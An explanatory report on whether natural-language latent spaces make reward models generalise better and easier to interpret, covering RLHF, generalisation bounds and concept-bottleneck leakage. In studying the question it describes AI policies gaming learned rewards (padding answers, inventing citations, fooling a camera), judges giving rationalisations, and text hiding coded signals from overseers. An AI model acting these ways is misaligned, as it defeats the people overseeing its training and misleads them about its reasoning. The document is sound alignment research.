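# Natural language inside reward models: generalisation, interpretability and the risk of rationalisation

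## The 2018 proposal and the terms it needs

A reward model learns from human judgements how to score an AI system's behaviour. Developers then use the scores to train that system, called the policy. This is the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique best known for helping to turn text predictors into chat assistants such as ChatGPT. A typical reward model maps its input straight to a number, and nobody can tell what it has learned to reward just by looking at the number or the network that computed it.

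As a remedy, Leike, Krueger and colleagues at DeepMind suggested in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) that the reward model use ordinary language to represent what it has learned. They thought this might help the model cope with new situations and make it easier for people to understand. They also saw a risk that the model could learn to produce explanations that sound right but have little to do with how it reached its score.

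### How a reward model learns from comparisons

The modern method comes from Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips of an agent playing an Atari game or moving a simulated robot, and asked which clip was better. Each answer took three to five seconds on average. One neural network, the reward model, learned to predict the answers. Another network, the policy, learned to maximise the predicted reward, and the contractors compared new clips of its behaviour while training ran. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which a reward function is hard to write by hand.

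Choices between clips are not yet scores. The bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each item a hidden strength $r$ and assumes that the probability of a person preferring A to B depends only on the difference in strength:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Christiano and colleagues liken this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded human choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising this loss over all the comparisons:

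$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 2.0 and answer B a score of 1.0. The difference is 1, so the model predicts that a person will prefer A with probability 0.73. If the person chose A, the loss is $-\ln 0.73 \approx 0.31$, and training widens the gap a little. If the person chose B, the loss is $-\ln 0.27 \approx 1.31$, and the correction is nearly three times as strong, because it is proportional to the probability the model gave to the wrong outcome (0.73 rather than 0.27). Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same losses, which is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, warns against interpreting a raw score as an absolute measure of quality.

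The training label records only which answer won, not why. If annotators tend to prefer accurate answers, and accurate answers in the data also tend to be long, then a network that scores length and a network that scores accuracy can reach a similar loss. The Bradley–Terry loss does not favour the annotators' reason over another that fits the same choices. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) lists length bias among the known difficulties of RLHF.

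### Why the scores must hold on unfamiliar behaviour

Contractors in the 2017 experiments gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and the reward model had to score the rest. The policy also changes as it trains, so the behaviour being scored drifts away from the behaviour that people labelled. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, call this reward shift and give it a separate term in their bound on how badly RLHF can generalise.

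Leike and colleagues want the reward model to be accurate even on states the agent has never visited, for two reasons. A model that underrates a good but untried course of action will never encourage the policy to try it. If the model overrates a bad one, it will steer the policy towards that action, which may do damage before a person sees the result.

Training a policy is also a search, and it tends to find behaviour that the reward model overrates. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* by freezing a fully trained reward model and training a new agent against it from scratch. The agent's reward according to the frozen model kept rising while its actual game score collapsed. This is reward hacking, in which a policy raises its reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. One defence is to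 keep collecting human feedback during training, so that people can correct a loophole once the agent starts to use it. Christiano and colleagues found that this stopped the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

The problem persisted when the field moved from games to text. Lambert recounts a 2022 experiment in which Bai and colleagues split a set of human preferences in half and trained one reward model on each half. They trained a policy against the first model and used the second to check it. After roughly 150,000 training samples, gains on the first model stopped carrying over to the second. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that prompts out-of-distribution for the reward model, meaning unlike the data it was trained on, often made policy training unstable or made it collapse, though larger reward models held up better. The developers partly avoided the problem by drawing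 their policy-training prompts from the reward model's own dataset and leaving out mathematics and competitive programming. In early runs that kept the mathematics prompts, performance on the AIME25 mathematics benchmark fell by 2%.

So a design that made reward models generalise more reliably, or at least let people predict where they would fail, would be valuable.

### What section 5.5 claims

The proposal takes up less than a page in section 5.5 of the 2018 paper. The section begins with uses of language that do not change the inside of the reward model. People could state the task as a written instruction, and they could give feedback in sentences, which a system would translate into training data. The claims relevant to this report are about the latent space, the space of internal representations between a model's input and its output. Leike and colleagues make several of these claims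 without distinguishing them, but they should be assessed separately because one can be true while another is false.

They first suggest that a reward model whose latent space consists of language might generalise better, scoring new inputs more accurately. In support, they cite *Learning with Latent Language*, in which Andreas, Klein and Levine (2017) tested the idea on image classification, text editing and reinforcement learning, but not on reward models.

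Generalisation that people can predict is different from good generalisation. Suppose a reward model works from the sentence "good answers cite a source". Anyone who reads the sentence can guess that an answer with an invented citation will score well. The model generalises badly there, but a person could have foreseen the mistake and guarded against it. Another model could make fewer mistakes overall but make them in places nobody would think to look.

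The claim about distributional shift is that inputs unlike the training data might become very rare if that data covers the space of natural-language paragraphs densely enough. The reasoning seems to be roughly that a new level of a video game may share almost no pixels with the levels in training, yet a description such as "the player is standing still beside an enemy" could resemble thousands of descriptions the model has already learned to score. Leike and colleagues do not estimate how much text would be dense enough.

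On interpretability, they suggest that language might work better than visual techniques, which present a network's internals as pictures, especially for abstract, high-level concepts. For example, the short sentence "The agent is being dishonest" expresses an idea that it is unclear how to convey in a picture.

The passage ends with an important qualification. By default, a reward model's representations may not correspond to short expressions in natural language, so developers would probably have to train for that correspondence, and do so "without producing rationalizations". Readability would then be a training target, and any training target can have loopholes. The obvious loophole here is text that reads well but describes nothing in the model.

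Section 5.5 contains no experiment to support these ideas, and nearly every claim in it is hedged with "might" or "possibly". Leike and colleagues introduce all ten approaches, including language, as "directions to explore" and say that more research must show whether they are fruitful.

### From game frames to text

The proposal's setting has changed since 2018, when the successes that Leike and colleagues could cite for learned rewards came from gridworlds, Atari games and simulated motor control. The reward models scored frames and movements, and their quality varied even in these settings. Across the nine games that Ibarz and colleagues studied, the learned reward tracked the true score well in Beamrider and Q*bert but poorly in Breakout and Private Eye.

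Reward models are now usually built from language models, as *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) notes. In the standard construction, described by Lambert, the developer feeds a language model a prompt and an answer, and adds a small linear layer that converts the internal representation at the last token into one number. This is a scalar reward model. The main alternative, the generative reward model, writes its judgement as text. *RRC* (2026) sorts the mainstream designs into these two families and calls the scalar kind "discriminative". *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports training both. The generative one wrote a critique of the answer and then a score, and it worked only after the developers switched to a starting model that already reasoned before responding.

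The 2018 proposal has not come true by default. A scalar reward model of this kind reads language and has been trained on an enormous amount of it, but everything between the last word of the answer and the score consists of vectors, so the latent space is as unreadable as before. The change does bear on the conditional claim about density, though. Pretraining on web-scale text covers written language about as densely as anyone could have asked for in 2018, yet *Nemotron-Cascade* still ran into prompts that its text-reading reward models could not score properly. Training on a lot of text evidently does not make unfamiliar inputs harmless when the latent space is not itself made of text.

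### Where the text can sit

"Language inside a reward model" can mean at least four designs, and evidence about one says little about the others.

The design closest to the citation in section 5.5 uses a single description as the model's parameters. Andreas and colleagues first train an interpreter that produces an output from an input and a description. To learn a new concept, they keep the interpreter fixed and search for the description that gives the lowest loss on the training examples. A reward model built this way would consist of a fixed interpreter and, say, one paragraph on what makes an answer good, applied unchanged to every answer.

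Generative reward models write new reasons for each input instead. *GRAM-R²* (2025) describes the usual form, in which the model receives a prompt and two candidate answers, optionally writes a rationale, and then produces a label for the preferred answer. Training is not strictly necessary, because a prompt can turn an ordinary language model into a judge, meaning any language model that scores or compares answers. Lambert reprints a widely used prompt with instructions to give a short explanation before the verdict and not to let the length of the answers influence it.

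A natural language autoencoder can also produce text from a model that was not built to write it. It works on activations, the vectors of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one token. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) defines an activation verbaliser, which turns an activation $z$ into a description $v$, and an activation reconstructor, which turns the description back into a vector $\hat{z}$. The closer $\hat{z}$ is to $z$, the higher the description scores. In principle, one could use such a tool on a scalar reward model to read what the model represents just before it outputs its reward.

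Finally, language can serve only as an extra training signal. The clearest case in Lambert's account is an early system for checking grade-school mathematics. Its developers trained it to label solutions as right or wrong while it kept learning to predict the next word, which may have improved its internal representations. The system did not need to write anything when it scored a solution, and training on both tasks did not become standard practice.

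These designs differ in whether the verdict has to depend on the text. When a single description serves as the parameters, the verdict has to depend on it, because the description is the only part that learning on the new task has changed, and a different description gives a different reward model. When the text is only an extra training signal, the verdict cannot depend on it, because there is no text at scoring time. For the other two designs, the answer depends on the setup. An ordinary generative reward model still has access to both answers when it gives its verdict, so the verdict need not depend on the rationale at all. A developer could prevent this by passing only the rationale to a second model that gives the verdict. Similarly, a description read out of an activation has no effect on the verdict unless someone replaces the original activation with the vector reconstructed from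 the description and runs the rest of the network on it. Designs in which the verdict cannot bypass the text have a language bottleneck.

Text in a bottleneck can carry information that a reader does not get from reading it, which weakens the guarantee the bottleneck provides. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a variant whose descriptions copied, on average, a run of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the source document, against 2.8 for the baseline. A reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens of the document, with no description, recovered 0.64 of the variance in the activations, compared with about 0.8 for the full variant, so quotation alone could achieve much of the score. The researchers did not think this was a major issue on their current evaluations, but it shows how a text channel could support reconstruction without describing much.

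### Faithful, plausible, rationalised

Leike and colleagues do not define "rationalizations". In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) provide terms that make the worry precise. An explanation is plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. A judge's rationale is faithful if it names what determined the verdict, and a rationalisation if it is plausible but something else determined the verdict.

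Suppose a judge compares two answers to the question of when the Suez Canal opened. The short answer is "1859", the year construction began. The long answer runs to three paragraphs and gives the correct date, 1869. The judge picks the long answer and writes that it is more accurate. The verdict is right, and the stated reason is true and would be accepted by any reader.

Swapping the two dates makes the short answer correct and the long one wrong, but the judge still picks the long answer and again writes that it is more accurate. Swapping the lengths instead flips the verdict. The judge was therefore choosing by length, and its praise for accuracy was a rationalisation, even in the first comparison, where it happened to be true. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) points out that an explanation can be plausible and correct but still unfaithful, if the model reached the same conclusion another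 way. A faithful rationale here would have read "I chose it because it is longer", which is a poor justification but very useful for a developer to know. A policy trained against this judge would learn to pad its answers while the judge continued to describe them as accurate.

The example does not require an intention to deceive. Jacovi and Goldberg describe systems that learn to write explanations by imitating human ones, and observe that such training favours plausibility but does not guarantee faithfulness. The human explanations may be no more faithful. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) traces plausibility to the stories people tell after the fact to justify what they did.

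Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by reading it, however carefully, because anyone who knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. Exposing the Suez judge took an intervention, which was to change the answers and check the verdict again. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) likewise requires, in more philosophical terms, that a check on an explanation be able to refute it. Jacovi and Goldberg add that strict faithfulness is probably unattainable, because any explanation simplifies what it explains, and they would rather measure how faithful a method is, on which tasks and for which inputs.

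Under these definitions, the 2018 claim about interpretability needs faithful or nearly faithful text, but the claim about better generalisation does not. A judge might score more accurately after writing out reasons even if they misdescribe how it decided, for instance because writing them gives the network more computation. A language bottleneck does not rule out rationalisation either. If one model writes "the long answer is more accurate" because the answer is long, and a second model reads only that sentence and votes accordingly, the verdict depends completely on the text, but the text is still a rationalisation. A single description that applies to every input is less prone to this, because the system must fix the wording before it sees the case and so cannot adapt it to justify a particular verdict.

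## Theoretical arguments for and against a language latent space

The single-description design also has the clearest mathematical case for good generalisation. There are comparatively few short descriptions, so a search through them is unlikely to find one that fits the training data only by chance.

### Why a short description should generalise

Suppose a fixed interpreter compares answers using one description of $k$ tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of $V$. The developers choose the description that agrees best with $n$ human comparisons. They know the description's training error, the share of those comparisons it gets wrong, but they want to know its true error, the share it would get wrong on new comparisons from the same source.

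If they had picked the description before looking at the data, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent samples, would apply directly. The probability that the true error exceeds the training error by more than $\epsilon$ would be at most $e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$. But they pick after looking, so they could land on a description that merely got lucky. There are $V^k$ candidates, so the probability that any of them misleads by more than $\epsilon$ is at most $V^k e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\epsilon$ gives a bound that holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

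$$\text{true error} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{k \ln V + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

For 20 tokens, a vocabulary of 50,000 and $\delta = 0.05$, the numerator is about 219, so the gap is at most about 0.33 with 1,000 comparisons and 0.10 with 10,000. With 10,000 comparisons, a description that gets 15% of the training comparisons wrong would get at most about 25% of new ones wrong.

This count treats "good answers cite a source" as no more likely than a string of random tokens. Developers can get better probabilities from a language model, as long as they fix them before seeing the data. The term $k \ln V$ then becomes $-\ln P$, where $P$ is the probability the language model gives to the description. If each token adds 3 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), 20 tokens add 60 instead of 216, and the bounds on the gap shrink to about 0.18 and 0.06.

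Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*, applied this reasoning to CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them with written prompts. Their version of the formula is slightly looser and would give about 0.19 and 0.06 in the example above. For handwritten prompts on ImageNet, a large image-classification benchmark, it guaranteed an error of at most 31.9%, and the measured test error was 25.6%. Among the earlier guarantees they list whose priors were not tuned on the data, the best was 93%. They also trained prompts on partly randomised labels. Ordinary deep networks can memorise such labels, but the prompts could not, and their training and test accuracy fell together as the share of random labels grew.

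Preference datasets for a specific purpose can be much smaller than ImageNet. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, report that the earlier method gives no useful guarantee below about 1,000 examples. They tried to improve on it using a task closer to a reward model's, in which a language model judges whether online comments are hate speech. With 150–300 examples and a prior that took the task into account, their best prompt, "Is this hate speech?", had a guaranteed error of at most 46.8% and a test error of 11.2%, so the guarantee was informative but very loose. A much longer prompt, optimised for training accuracy alone, made fewer errors in training (8.7% against 13.1%) but more on the test (14.1%), as the theory would predict, though the confidence intervals overlap. The prompts took roughly 2 to 6 nats per token to encode, so the figure of 3 in the example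 is plausible, if a bit optimistic for very short descriptions.

### What the bound leaves out

The bound limits the gap between training error and true error, but a very inaccurate classifier can still have a small gap. On OfficeHome, another image dataset, one set of handwritten prompts tested by Akinwande and colleagues had a training error of 92.6% and a test error of 92.8%. Similarly, if no 20-token description captures what people like about an answer, even the best one will predict their preferences poorly, with about the same error rate on training comparisons as on new ones.

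A method with a weak guarantee can also generalise very well. Akinwande and colleagues compared prompts with a linear classifier on CLIP's internal features, using 20 images per class from the CIFAR-10 dataset. The prompts' error was guaranteed to be at most 63.4%, while the linear classifier's bound was 259%, which guarantees nothing. Yet the linear classifier, which uses unreadable vectors, had a test error of 3.8%, compared with 13.8% for the prompts. This seems like a serious problem for using the bound to argue that language generalises better, because scalar reward models also apply a linear layer to a model's internal features. The bound supports the narrower claim that short descriptions make it easier to know in advance how large the average error could be.

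Even this requires the interpreter to be independent of the comparisons. If it was trained on them, it may have memorised some of the answers, and the length of the description no longer measures how much the whole system has fitted to the data. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge they cannot rule this out for CLIP, whose training data is not public. A reward model whose interpreter learned from web text has the same problem if that text included the preference dataset.

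The argument does not extend to a generative reward model that writes new reasons for each input. Training selects the weights that write the rationales, so the count has to cover the possible settings of those weights, even if each rationale is only 20 tokens long. For 8 billion weights of 16 bits each, the same formula would require more than 44 billion comparisons to guarantee anything. Tighter bounds might require fewer, but the improvement would not come from the rationales being short.

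### Whether training text can be dense enough

The bound also assumes that new comparisons come from the same distribution as the training data, so it does not cover the reward shift that comes with policy training. The density argument from the 2018 proposal is meant to cover that case.

No corpus can literally cover the space of paragraphs densely. A vocabulary of 50,000 gives about $10^{470}$ sequences of 100 tokens. Most are gibberish, but at 3 nats per token, something like $e^{300} \approx 10^{130}$ are plausible. A corpus of $10^{15}$ tokens contains at most $10^{15}$ stretches of 100 tokens, so it would miss practically all the plausible ones. Even at 20 tokens, there are around $10^{26}$ plausible sentences, far more than the corpus could contain.

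The argument therefore depends on interpolation, which requires a measure of distance between paragraphs under which an unfamiliar paragraph is usually close to a familiar one, and close paragraphs deserve similar scores. The first condition holds only if few dimensions matter. Dividing each dimension into ten intervals gives 100,000 cells to cover in five dimensions, but $10^{20}$ in twenty. The second condition fails whenever a small change in wording reverses the meaning. "The bridge is safe to cross" and "the bridge is not safe to cross" differ by one word, and a scorer that puts them close together will make the dangerous mistake of scoring them similarly.

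*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* shows how much depends on the measure of distance. It compares ordinary scalar reward models, which it calls explicit, with implicit reward models, whose score is based on how much more probable the trained language model finds an answer than the original model did:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

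Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $\pi$ the trained model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the original one and $\beta$ a constant. Both kinds can start from the same language model and train on the same comparisons with the same loss. If the internal representations stay fixed, one training step changes an explicit model's score for a new answer in proportion to

$$\langle h_{\text{new}},\; h_{\text{chosen}} - h_{\text{rejected}} \rangle$$

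where each $h$ is the vector for a prompt and answer together. The new answer's score goes up if its vector resembles that of the chosen answer more than that of the rejected one, whatever words it uses. The corresponding formula for an implicit model has additional terms that depend on which tokens the answers share. As a result, a step that raises the score of a chosen answer can lower the score of its paraphrase.

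The researchers prove this for a very simple case, with fixed representations, one-token answers and training data that both models can fit perfectly. On pairs of answers whose tokens never appeared in training, the implicit model's accuracy stays at chance (50%). The explicit model eventually ranks correctly every pair that the widest-margin linear separator of the training vectors would rank correctly. It can therefore generalise to new words, but only if the representations are already well organised.

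In a controlled experiment, explicit and implicit reward models were trained to prefer answers that agreed with a statement over answers that disagreed. Both had perfect accuracy on the original wordings. On paraphrases, the explicit models remained perfect, while the implicit models' accuracy fell to about 2%, far below chance. In more realistic tests, with six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, the implicit models also tended to do worse on paraphrased or translated answers. They did as well or better when the subject changed, for example from general chat to mathematics or code, so reliance on tokens does not explain every failure to generalise.

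These results undermine the assumption that working with words is enough to generalise by meaning. In these experiments, the vectors captured the shared meaning of two differently worded answers, but a score tied to the exact tokens did not. A scorer that reads text from a language latent space would still need good vectors to interpolate between sentences. The results are not evidence against judges that write reasons, since the paper also finds that asking the language model whether an answer is good, and using the probability of "Yes" as the reward, behaves like the explicit models.

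Suppose the interpolation works for nearly all ordinary text. A policy can still defeat it, because training increases the probability of whatever scores well, however rare it was. A common form of policy training maximises reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$. The ideal solution is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose 1 in 10,000 answers from the starting model contains some odd phrasing that the reward model overrates by 10 points, all other answers score the same, and $\beta = 1$. Since $e^{10}$ is about 22,000, the fully trained policy uses the odd phrasing 69% of the time. A test set of 1,000 ordinary answers would have a 90% chance of not containing it even once. Text that is very rare in the training data can thus become most of what the reward model sees.

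If the scorer sees only a description of the behaviour, written by another model, the policy no longer controls the scorer's input directly. But this mostly moves the problem to the model that writes the description. For example, a robot hand could hover between the camera and a ball, so that the description reads "the hand is holding the ball". That sentence is ordinary, and the scorer handles it as it did in training. The unfamiliar input was the picture, and dense coverage of paragraphs does not make unfamiliar pictures rare.

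### When the right factors have names

Language might also help by leaving out whatever is irrelevant to the reward. *Latent Reward* (Qu, Jiang et al., 2025) proves a result of this kind for tasks in which an agent receives only one total reward at the end of an episode and a model must work out how much each step contributed. In its method, a language model writes a short program $\phi$ that turns the state $s$ and action $a$ into a few named factors. For a simulated humanoid learning to stand up, these included the torso's height and stability and the force applied at the joints. A second model $f$ learns to turn the factors into a reward for each step.

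The theorem assumes that some function $f^*$ satisfies $r(s,a) = f^*(\phi(s,a))$, so two situations with the same factor values always deserve the same reward. Let $|D|$ be the number of possible combinations of factor values, and $|S||A|$ the number of possible state–action pairs. Regret is the total reward lost relative to the best policy. Over $K$ episodes of $T$ steps, with probability at least $1-\delta$, it is at most of order

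$$T\,|D|\,\sqrt{K}\,\log(KT/\delta)$$

Using the factors replaces $|S||A|$, the number of state-action pairs, with $|D|$, the number of factor combinations, in the regret bound. The bound on the error of the estimated rewards also improves, growing with $\sqrt{|D|}$ instead of $\sqrt{|S||A|}$. For example, twenty yes/no features and ten actions make about 10 million state-action pairs, while five factors with four levels each make 1,024 combinations, so the factors make the regret bound about 10,000 times smaller.

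The proof holds for any fixed function that never merges situations that deserve different rewards, whether or not the function uses language. The language model contributes a good guess at such a function, based on general knowledge of the task. This seems to help in practice, since Qu and colleagues found that their factors worked significantly better than a compression learned without language. The robot experiments don't test the theorem directly, though, because their factors take continuous values and $|D|$ is not finite.

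The theorem relies heavily on the assumption and does not cover the case where it is false. Suppose an answer is worth 1 if its citation is real and 0 if the citation is invented, and 90% of the citations in the training data are real. If $\phi$ records only whether an answer cites something, the best $f$ scores every answer with a citation 0.9. More data will not help, because $\phi$ has already discarded the difference between real and invented citations. If invented citations are easier to produce than real ones, a policy can then switch to inventing all of them. Its predicted reward stays at 0.9 while its actual reward falls to 0. The loss recurs in every episode, so regret can grow in proportion to $K$ instead of $\sqrt{K}$, however small $|D|$ is.

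The basic objection to a language latent space is that text discards information, some of which may matter. If a list of concepts omits whether a citation is real, a developer who notices can add it. Other factors, such as the timing that makes a joke funny, may have no convenient name. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) gives the condition formally as $I(Y; X \mid C) > 0$, meaning that the input $X$ still carries information about the correct label $Y$ once the concepts $C$ are known.

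### Leakage through the bottleneck

Training for accurate verdicts pushes a model to pass on the missing information anyway. Researchers have studied this in concept bottleneck models, where one network maps an input to human-named concepts and another maps those concepts to a prediction. For example, the first might turn movement data into "increased tremors", and the second might use that to diagnose Parkinson's disease. Leakage occurs when the learned concepts carry information beyond what their names mean.

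In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digit images, then trained a network to output the probabilities of two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". A second network had to use these probabilities to predict whether the digit was odd or even. Its accuracy should have been only 50%, because the true answer to both concepts was always no, but it reached 69%. The probabilities reflected how much each image looked like a 4 or a 5, which gave the second network some information about which digit it was. This information leaked even though the two networks were trained separately and the first was not trained on the odd-or-even task.

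They also tested what happens when a relevant concept has no name. The task was to predict whether at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but the bottleneck had concepts for only the first two. A network given the true values of those two concepts reached an AUC of 0.875 (AUC is the probability that a random positive case scores above a random negative one). When both stages were trained together, the AUC was 0.999. The two named concepts had come to carry information about the third number, even though it was independent of both. So when the vocabulary is incomplete, a model can either lose information, and with it accuracy, or leak that information into concepts whose names don't cover it.

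*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as the accuracy a model achieves beyond the best possible from the true concepts, which would be 19 percentage points in the digit example. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines leakage about the task for each concept separately, as $I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$, meaning that the learned concept $\hat{C}_i$ carries more information about the label than the true concept $C_i$ does. Researchers disagree about whether leakage is always bad. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* allows that leakage about the task could be useful, if well controlled, when the concepts are incomplete, but considers leakage between concepts always undesirable. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) argues that the more information leaks, the less overseers can see of the model's actual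 reasoning. I think this problem is hard to avoid in a reward model that people are supposed to oversee by reading.

One remedy is to pass on only yes-or-no concepts instead of probabilities, which *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes as an ad hoc fix. Text has a similar advantage because it has no decimal places in which to hide extra information. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts could capture a surprising amount about the digit images, and a sentence can carry much more information. At 3 nats per token, a 20-token description can carry about 87 bits, while a verdict between two answers needs only one. A model could write "clear" when the better-scoring answer is long and "lucid" when it is short. A person would read both words as the same praise, but a scorer trained alongside the model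 could learn to infer the length from them. Rewording the description would expose such a code, because a scorer that relied on the meaning would still give the same verdict.

Leakage also makes it harder for people to correct the model. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* notes that editing a leaky model's concepts can lower its accuracy, because the edit supplies the intended meaning but removes the extra information. Similarly, an overseer who replaced "lucid" with "clear" just to tidy the wording could unintentionally flip a verdict.

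### Interpreters that read words differently

Even a description that contains no code can mislead if the interpreter understands a word differently from the reader. Suppose the description is "good answers are balanced". A person might take this to mean that an answer should weigh the evidence fairly, while an interpreter might apply it as "give both sides equal space". The two readings would agree on most questions about politics or restaurants, so the description could fit the training comparisons very well. But they would favour different answers to the question of whether the Earth is flat. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) makes the general point that a model can predict a concept accurately without the concept having the meaning people give it.

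The description-length bound does not rule this out, since it covers whatever the interpreter does with the tokens, however strange. The description need not be readable at all. Akinwande and colleagues found that adding a language-model prior to their search did not make the resulting prompts much more coherent, and that restricting the search to English words made them only slightly more interpretable. A developer could therefore have a valid guarantee about a description's average error and still be unable to predict from reading it which answers the interpreter will favour. Testing whether people can make that prediction would require showing them the description and asking them to guess the verdicts, using cases like the flat Earth where a wrong reading would lead to a wrong guess.

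## Controlled experiments with language as the latent space

The 2018 proposal cites only one set of experiments, by Andreas and colleagues, for its claim about generalisation. They built the single-description design and compared it with learners that represent a new task as a vector. Later work questioned whether the description itself caused the improvement. Recent comparisons of reasoning in text and in vectors mostly favour vectors or find little difference.

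### How a learner writes its own description

The learner trains its interpreter $f$ on tasks that come with descriptions. For images, $f(x; w)$ is the probability that a picture $x$ fits a description $w$. The interpreter turns both into vectors and takes their dot product:

$$f(x; w) = \sigma\big(\text{enc}(w)^\top \text{rep}(x)\big)$$

The same tasks train a proposal model $q$, which works in the opposite direction and writes a description from examples. A new task comes with examples but no description, so the learner samples several from $q$, tries each one on the examples, and keeps the one with the lowest loss:

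$$\hat{w} = \arg\min_{w \in \{w_1, \dots, w_m\}} \sum_j L\big(f(x_j; w),\, y_j\big)$$

It then answers new cases with $f(x; \hat{w})$.

In one image task, the learner gets four pictures of coloured shapes but not the sentence they all fit, "a red ellipse is to the right of an ellipse". The proposal model averages the pictures' vectors and generates ten candidate sentences. The interpreter scores how well each candidate fits the pictures, and the best fit here was "a red shape is to the right of a red semicircle". The interpreter then compared a fifth picture with that sentence and classified it as a fit, which was correct.

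The learner trained on 9,000 described tasks and was tested on 1,000. Half the test tasks used concepts from training with new pictures, and the other half used new concepts. The learner was right 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 64% for the two best baselines. One baseline, Meta, averages the vectors of the four examples and compares the fifth picture with the average. The other, Meta+Joint, does the same but also learns to predict descriptions during training.

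The learner's lead was smaller on new concepts, which matter most for the claim about unfamiliar inputs. It scored 72% on validation tasks with new concepts, against 69% for Meta+Joint. With about 500 such tasks, each score has a standard error of around 2 percentage points, so a gap of 3 points could easily be chance.

String editing gave a much clearer result. The learner saw five words, each before and after the same unknown change, such as replacing every "o" with "un", and had to apply that change to a sixth word. Crowdworkers wrote the training descriptions. The learner produced exactly the right string in 76% of test cases, compared with 62% for Meta and 59% for Meta+Joint.

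However, much of this advantage seems to come from searching over many descriptions. When the learner wrote only one description per task, it scored 66% on the validation set, the same as Meta. With 100 candidate descriptions, it scored 80%. Text makes it easy to propose many hypotheses and throw out those that fail on the examples, but Meta computed a single vector and had no comparable search. The experiment therefore doesn't show how a learner would do if it could test 100 candidate vectors.

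Andreas and colleagues also replaced English with regular expressions, a formal notation for patterns in text. With 100 candidates, the learner scored 76%, slightly below its score with English. The researchers suggest that the variety of human wording may have helped the learner avoid overfitting. But when the learner received the correct regular expression, it scored 88%, compared with 75% when it received a person's description. Some of those descriptions were uninformative, such as "I have no idea". Replacing the learned interpreter with a program that executed candidate regular expressions exactly gave 90%. So English was useful when the learner had to both guess the rule and learn what the words meant, but a formal language was better when a program could run it exactly.

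In the last experiment, an agent looked for buried treasure on small maps. The treasure was always in the same place relative to some landmark, for example one square to the right of a triangle, but the agent didn't know which landmark or which direction. With no examples to start from, the proposal model sampled 100 instructions that resembled those in training. The agent tried them and kept the one that earned the most reward. Once it had settled on an instruction, its score rose quickly and immediately beat that of a baseline that learned a separate vector for each task. This is probably because even a random instruction describes purposeful behaviour, while a policy with random weights mostly acts aimlessly. Training the policy further improved the score again, but afterwards the instruction alone no longer determined what the agent did.

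### Right answers from wrong descriptions

Andreas and colleagues remark that the descriptions their learner infers for images "rarely match the ground truth", even though its answers are usually right. Some mismatches are harmless. For one task, the true description was "a white ellipse is to the left of a green cross" and the learner wrote "a green cross is to the right of a white ellipse", which means the same thing. In other cases, a partly correct description was enough. For example, a description that correctly included a circle could rule out the test picture.

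The red semicircle is a more serious mismatch, because the concept was about two ellipses. Anyone who took the sentence literally would expect the model to reject a picture with a red ellipse next to another ellipse and no semicircle. Yet the interpreter scored this sentence as a better fit to the four examples than the other nine candidates. Either the others were even worse or "semicircle" matches more shapes for the interpreter than it would for a person.

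The string-editing tasks show this more clearly because the output reveals how the interpreter applied the words. One rule replaced the last two letters of certain words with "mu". The learner described it as "change last to m u if consonant", which taken literally turns "prompters" into "promptermu", but the interpreter produced the correct answer, "promptemu". For another rule, the learner correctly wrote "change all o to u n", but the interpreter turned "regulation" into "regulatinun" instead of "regulatiunn". A person reading these descriptions would have mispredicted the interpreter's output both times.

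The interpreter used these descriptions to produce its answers, so they are not rationalisations in the sense of reasons that played no part in the answer. The bottleneck made the answer depend on the words, but not necessarily on what the words mean to a person. Andreas and colleagues call their models more interpretable, but they did not test whether people could use the descriptions to predict the answers.

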